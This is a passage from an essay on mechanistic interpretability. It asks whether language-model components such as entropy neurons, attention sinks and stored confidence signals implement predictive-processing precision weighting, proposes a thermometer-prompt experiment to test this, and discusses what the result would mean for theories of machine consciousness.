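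The match is weaker in two respects. First, a base model's logits are trained to predict text, so they don't score how well a token would bring about preferred outcomes or provide useful information. Second, policy precision should rise when the system has good reason to trust its ranking of the options, but the best-studied entropy neuron, 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small, responds to copying by lowering confidence, even as an exact copy becomes easier to predict. Neuron 11.2870 fits better because it is active mainly at the start of a repeat, when the copy is most likely to fail. This is why the table's entry for context is "partly".

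Entropy neurons cannot serve as sensory precision because they act too late in the network. In the thermometer prompt, a mechanism that gives A less weight has to act while the forecast and the two readings can still have separate effects. By the last feed-forward layer, attention has already combined them at the final token. If the model's most likely answer is then "12", a larger $T$ makes "11" and "13" more likely in the same way whether the doubt concerns A, B or the forecast. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* makes the general point that a final-layer neuron "can only affect the final logit distribution".

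These neurons may all be in the last layer because researchers looked for them there. Stolfo and colleagues chose the last feed-forward layer because it has a direct path to the final normalisation, which rules out interactions with other layers. Tighidet and colleagues also searched only that layer and list this as a limitation. This is a reason to search for similar neurons in earlier layers, but it does not change the conclusion about the neurons already found.

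### Does the sampled token pass the estimate on?

A stronger reply is that each sampled token becomes part of the model's input, so flattening one distribution can change everything the model writes afterward. If the model samples "Lyon" where it would otherwise have sampled "Paris", the rest of the answer may be about Lyon.

All of this influence passes through the choice of token, because later positions cannot access the last feed-forward layer's output. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) ranks the places where uncertainty can be measured by how much information they carry. The hidden state determines the token distribution, which in turn determines the distribution over meanings, and information can be lost at each step. Sampling loses still more because it reduces a distribution to one token.

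The sampled token carries little information about the model's uncertainty estimate. Suppose "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille" have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and an entropy neuron halves these logits at random half the time. "Paris" has a probability of 0.67 when the neuron is active and 0.87 when it is not. Knowing for certain whether the neuron was active would take one bit of information, but the sampled token provides only about 0.05 bits on average. Under greedy decoding it provides none, because "Paris" is the most likely token in both cases.

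These traces could add up over a long passage, since frequent unlikely words suggest a flat distribution. A later pass could also compute something like a prediction error by comparing the sampled token with what the middle layers had predicted at the previous position. But the entropy neuron affects only which token is sampled, not the middle layers' prediction. Neither the traces nor the comparison gives the model an estimate of how reliable thermometer A is.

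The text can carry an estimate of reliability. If the model writes "thermometer A is unreliable", every later position can attend to those words. An entropy neuron could make that sentence more likely by flattening the distribution, but it would also make other unlikely sentences more likely, so the estimate would have to come from whatever part of the model favoured those particular words.

### Word frequency as a prior

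In models with LayerNorm, the fixed bias in the final normalisation brings entropy neurons closer to the textbook formula. With $c_i$ for the context part of a token's logit and $b_i$ for its fixed bias, and up to a constant,

$$\log p_i = \frac{1}{T}\,c_i + b_i$$

In the thermometer formula, $\lambda_x$ plays the same role as $1/T$. It multiplies the evidence but not the prior. Just as lowering $\lambda_x$ moves the estimate towards the expectation, lowering $1/T$ moves the output towards the prior and can change which token is most probable.

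However, the evidence and prior in this mechanism are very different from an ideal observer's. The forecast and both thermometer readings are part of $c$, so a larger $T$ weakens all three. The prior, $b$, encodes how common each word is. An ideal observer who came to doubt the thermometers would move towards the forecast of 10 degrees, whereas a model that relied on this mechanism would move towards whichever numbers are common in text.

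Token frequency neurons directly change the strength of this prior. Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M raises confidence in some contexts and lowers it in others, which is consistent with precision weighting because a prior makes a conclusion more certain when the two agree and less certain when they conflict. The comparison still lacks evidence that the neuron's activation depends on how trustworthy the context is.

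Earlier layers could in principle use word frequency too. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, notes that in LLaMA 2 models the strongest direction of the unembedding matrix closely reflects token frequency, and any layer can write to the residual stream along that direction. The direct effect would still be to favor common or rare words. It would act as a weight on evidence only if it caused later layers to rely less on the context.

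### Information that the model barely uses

A probe may accurately measure a model's uncertainty even if that uncertainty has little effect on the model's behavior. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) gives an example from the N-back task, in which a model reads a list of letters and reports whether each matches the one $N$ places earlier. Models often mistake lures for matches. A lure is a letter that matches one at a nearby but wrong position. Gong tested 15 Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters.

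With $N=2$, a linear probe on the residual stream distinguished true matches from lures with a median AUROC of 1.00 at the best layer, compared with 0.63 for the models' own answers. Even when a model mistook a lure for a match, the probe correctly identified the lure in 95% of cases for the median model. The hidden state contained the information needed to avoid the error, but that information hardly affected the decision.

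Another problem with treating semantic entropy as precision is that it measures the spread of the final answers, not the reliability of each input. In the thermometer prompt, the forecast, A and B have precisions of 1, 3 and 1, and the final estimate has a precision of 5. If A and B swap their records, the best estimate moves from 11.6 to 8.4 but the total precision is still 5, so even a probe that read the total perfectly could not distinguish the two cases.

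A feature's effect on attention is only indirect evidence that it changes a source's weight, because a source can receive plenty of attention and still have little influence. In Gong's interventions, sharpening the attention of the three most important heads raised the models' sensitivity, $d'$, by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information that identified the competing items' letters raised it by 0.60, while removing a random part of the same size had no effect. On most missed matches, the heads had attended to the right item and the error occurred later.

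### Weighting or switching?

Entity-recognition features and stored confidence signals act in the middle of the network, where later layers can use them. Both affect what the model does, but they might work as switches that select a kind of response, such as naming a birthplace or declining to answer. Precision weighting would instead move an answer by degrees between the values that different sources support.

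Entity-recognition features act partly like a weight on a source and partly like a switch. They reduce attention to one name without necessarily affecting others, as a weight should. In a chat model they also trigger or suppress refusal, which looks more like a switch. The existing experiments cannot separate the two because their questions give the model only one source, what it learned about the name in training, so it has nothing else to rely on when attention to the name falls.

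Adding a second source of information would help show whether the unknown-entity feature reduces the weight of stored knowledge or is only a switch. Suppose a model learned that a player was born in Chicago, but the prompt gives Riga as the birthplace. If the feature reduces the weight of stored knowledge, steering it upwards should gradually raise the probability of "Riga" relative to "Chicago". If it is only a switch, the model should decline to answer while the ratio between the two probabilities stays about the same. The prompts that Tighidet and colleagues used would be easy to adapt because they already include a false statement that contradicts stored knowledge. Their study gave no information about the statement's source, so its reliability never varied.

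The familiarity these features track is also only loosely related to reliability. It indicates whether the model has stored much about a name, but the model can store false associations as firmly as facts.

The stored signal in Gemma 3 27B comes closer to an estimate of reliability, because it predicts whether the model will judge a particular answer to be wrong, but it applies to an answer the model has already given. In their study of abstention, Kumaran and colleagues describe a two-stage decision in which the model first forms its confidence, then compares it with a threshold. They call $1/|\beta_C|$ the policy temperature, where $\beta_C$ is the slope that relates confidence to abstention. A steep slope makes the decision nearly all-or-nothing. In this description, confidence is an input to the decision and the slope serves as policy precision. The researchers add that they are describing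 what the system computes, not how a transformer implements it.

Comparing confidence with a threshold acts as a soft switch. Confidence would act as a weight if it determined how far new evidence moved the model from its first answer. To test this, researchers could have a model estimate a quantity, give it a hint of fixed strength, and ask again. If confidence acts as a weight, replacing the stored confidence signal after the first estimate with one from a less confident case should make the hint change the estimate more. The published evidence on how Gemma revises its answers comes from probes, which cannot show whether confidence has this effect.

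### The same trick in earlier layers

The division that entropy neurons rely on also happens many times before the last layer, because each attention and feed-forward block normalises its input. Each token has its own residual stream and its own divisor, so in an early layer a model could weaken the signal from one token without weakening the others, which it could not do at the end.

Suppose a component adds a long vector to the stream at token $j$, in a direction that the next attention head ignores, and this multiplies the divisor there by $T_j$. The token's key and value both shrink by that factor. If $s_{i,j}$ and $v_j$ are the attention score and the value without the extra vector, the head's output at position $i$ is

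$$o_i = \sum_j a_{i,j}\,\frac{v_j}{T_j}, \qquad a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{s_{i,j}}{T_j}\right)$$

If two thermometers, A and B, each have a score of 2, each gets half of the attention. Doubling A's divisor lowers its score to 1 and its attention to 0.27. Its value also halves, so its contribution falls to about 27% of what it was. If both scores are −2, the same change has a much weaker effect. A's score rises to −1 and its attention to 0.73, so its contribution falls only to about 73% of what it was. A model could use this mechanism to weight sources, but it would also have to learn to control the scores.

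It would also need a direction that many later components don't use. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found something very similar in models as large as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. A few fixed entries of the residual stream are very large on nearly all tokens. They increase the divisor in RMSNorm, which shrinks every other entry, and RMSNorm's learned scale then almost completely removes the large entries themselves. In one 24.6-billion-parameter model, the scale for such an entry was as low as 0.004, compared with about 1 for most others. Qiu and colleagues call these entries residual sinks and conclude that they mainly serve to rescale the rest of the stream.

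So large models do have this machinery inside the network. But residual sinks look much the same whatever the input. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the sinks carry no information about specific inputs. A constant reduction in everything also cannot favour a reliable source over an unreliable one. Smaller differences between tokens could still matter, but the study did not compare them with reliability.

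#### Vectors that create attention sinks

The largest early writes do depend on the token. Cancedda traced one in LLaMA 2 13B, where the feed-forward layer of layer 3 adds a huge vector to the first token's residual stream, almost entirely within the weakest 5% of the unembedding matrix's directions. The vector stays there until the last few layers erase it. It makes the first token an attention sink, which receives attention that heads don't need to place elsewhere. Cancedda had originally suspected that models instead use these directions to carry long-range information without disturbing the next prediction.

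One experiment comes close to testing for a reliability signal. Cancedda swapped the content of the weakest directions between tokens at the same position in different texts. The first token is the same in every text, so the swap left the sink intact. If the other tokens stored their own weights in these directions, the swap should have caused a distinct jump in the loss. It didn't, whereas removing the same directions from the first token alone did. The test might still have missed a reliability signal, since sources in ordinary web text may seldom differ enough in reliability for the signal to affect the average loss, and the signal could also use other directions.

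Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, show that position largely determines which tokens receive these huge values. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced them when placed first in a text, but rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can also trigger them. Normalisation then removes most of the affected tokens' own content, making them nearly identical. However, this happens because of a token's position or type, not because the token is unreliable.

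Models can also work without the huge values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different kinds of normalisation, each on 100 billion tokens. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
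| After each block, and before it only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| None, with each entry squashed separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The last version is especially relevant because it squashes each entry separately, so no entry can shrink another. It predicted text as well as the standard model. But when Qiu and colleagues made the same replacement in a 2-billion-parameter model, the loss rose from 1.96 to 2.22. Learning rates may explain part of the disagreement. Qiu's standard model trained at about nine times the best rate for the replacement, whereas the 7-billion-parameter models used a low rate throughout. If so, rescaling may help training more than it helps the finished model.

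*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) likewise treats the huge values as regulators of the training signal, with a limited direct role when the model runs. The results of removing normalisation from GPT-2 also fit this view. When Baroni and colleagues removed the normalisation steps before attention, where a weight on sources would act, the loss showed only small jumps. The largest jumps came when they removed the steps before feed-forward layers, although they also removed these first.

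*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured the length of the residual stream in seven Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and found that it varied little, so most differences between hidden states are differences in direction. Tripling a token's divisor would require a perpendicular vector about 2.8 times as long as the rest of its stream, and such a large difference in length would be easy to notice. But a model could keep the total length constant and change the share of it that later layers don't use. Ruling this out would require measuring that share for each token.

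#### Attention sinks as a gain control

The sink itself may be a better candidate for precision weighting than the vector that creates it. A sink token's value vector is usually short, so attention placed there adds almost nothing to the output. If the sink's value is zero and its score is $s_0$, a head's output is the average of the other values, weighted by attention and multiplied by

$$g = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}}{e^{s_0}+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

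This has the same form as $\lambda_x/(\lambda_m+\lambda_x)$, the weight on a prediction error, with $e^{s}$ in place of precision. Evidence from multiple tokens also adds up correctly. If one token matches the query as well as the sink does, $g$ is 1/2. If two tokens do, $g$ is 2/3, which is also the combined weight of two independent thermometers when each thermometer and the expectation have a precision of 1.

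Experiments with gates suggest that models use attention sinks for this kind of control. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues gave attention heads a gate that depended on the current hidden state, the sinks largely disappeared, but they remained when the gate depended only on position or token identity. The sinks' function therefore seems to vary with context.

Attention scores still measure relevance rather than reliability, and repeating a statement doubles its total weight even though the repetition is not independent evidence. To weight sources by reliability, a model would have to lower the scores of unreliable tokens. Entity-recognition features do something similar for unfamiliar names, so they are the most promising place to look for a connection between attention and reliability.

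### An experiment that would decide the question

The studies of these mechanisms did not vary a source's reliability while keeping its statement the same. The thermometer prompt makes this possible by keeping thermometer A's reading fixed and changing only its record of past errors, from small errors to an equal number of large ones in the same format.

The first thing to measure is behaviour. The researcher would ask for a whole number, calculate the average of the model's probability distribution over numbers, and see how much it moves when A's reading changes from 13 to 15:

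$$w_A = \frac{\hat\theta(15)-\hat\theta(13)}{2}$$

An ideal observer would have a $w_A$ of 0.60 when A's precision is 3 and 0.14 when it is 1/3. If the model's $w_A$ doesn't change with the record, there is no precision weighting to explain. The model should answer immediately, because a reasoning model could otherwise calculate the weights in its written working, which would not show that the network has an internal weighting mechanism.

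The next step is to find where the change in influence arises. The researcher would run the prompt with the poor record, insert a hidden state from the run with the good record at layer $\ell$, and calculate how much of the difference returns:

$$R_\ell = \frac{w_A^{\text{patched}}-w_A^{\text{poor}}}{w_A^{\text{good}}-w_A^{\text{poor}}}$$

The hidden state at A's reading can contain A's reliability only if A's record comes earlier in the prompt, because attention cannot carry information back to earlier tokens. If the record comes after the reading, any weighting has to happen at later tokens. A model that weights A correctly in both orders must therefore have a more flexible mechanism than a label attached to the reading.

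Four interventions would then separate the possible routes. In each, the researcher runs the prompt with the good record but holds one quantity at its value from the run with the poor record:

1. the attention from later tokens to A's reading;
2. the divisors in the normalisation steps at A's reading;
3. the value vectors that heads copy from A's reading;
4. the divisor in the final normalisation.

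If the first intervention removes most of the change in $w_A$, the model weights A through attention. If the second does, the model uses an early version of the entropy neurons' mechanism. The third would also detect a change in how the model represents the reading itself, so we would also need to check whether the number is still readable. The fourth should have little effect if the weighting happens before the conclusion forms. If only the fourth has an effect, that would suggest the model adjusts its output.

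These tests should hold all other divisors fixed, because normalisation causes self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replacing the output of one attention head in Pythia 160M shrank the final divisor on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. Blocking one source could therefore make the others look more heavily weighted even if the model had no estimate of reliability.

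A few variations would test for simpler explanations:

- Giving the poor record to B, or to a third thermometer with no current reading, would show whether any mention of large errors has the same effect.
- Stating that A is accurate only in dry weather would test whether the weight adjusts to context.
- Making A read exactly two degrees too high every time would separate precision from general distrust. An ideal observer would correct A's reading to 12 and still give it a lot of weight, whereas a model that merely distrusts instruments with bad records would lower $w_A$.

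### What the result would mean for consciousness

Under the theory of Laukkonen and colleagues, a model that passed all five tests would have one ingredient of consciousness. It would still need the others, including a hyper-model that controls the weighting at every level. Nobody has shown that any of the mechanisms described here controls weighting in this way. Entity-recognition features change attention, but there is no evidence that the model also represents the change and uses that information elsewhere. The stored confidence signal affects what the model reports, but nobody has shown that it sets the weights on incoming information. Under this theory, a single signal that both set those weights and affected the model's reports would be more interesting than a better version of either mechanism.

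Another gap is that predictive processing applies precision to prediction errors, while the tests measure only whether a model weights its sources. An attention head adds what it retrieves to the residual stream whether or not the model had already predicted it. A model could therefore combine thermometer readings perfectly without having anything that corresponds to a prediction error.

The stored confidence signal is the nearest match to perceptual reality monitoring because it seems to evaluate the model's own answer, though that answer is a statement rather than a perception. The indicator for perceptual reality monitoring also requires a strong disposition to update beliefs in line with the monitor's output. Gemma 3 27B's disposition is weak at best, since it accepts 68% of its wrong answers when asked to check them.

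Engineers can produce the same effect as entropy neurons by changing the sampling temperature, and it would be odd if that made a system more or less conscious. This is a reason to doubt that entropy neurons matter for consciousness, even though theories that stress action selection might seem to give them some importance if they counted as policy precision.

Even a complete functional match would not settle whether a language model is conscious, since a short Kalman filter program that adjusted its noise estimates to the weather could pass all five tests. People also disagree about whether any computation is enough for consciousness. In their 2023 report on indicators of consciousness, Butlin, Long and colleagues adopt the working assumption that the right computations are sufficient. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology would reject that assumption but could still accept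 every experimental result.

Failing the tests would be just as hard to interpret. A theory that requires precision weighting for consciousness implies that a model without any is not conscious. But entropy neurons or probes could fail the tests even if other parts of the network would pass, and most of the experiments used models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. A failure would not affect theories that do not rely on precision.
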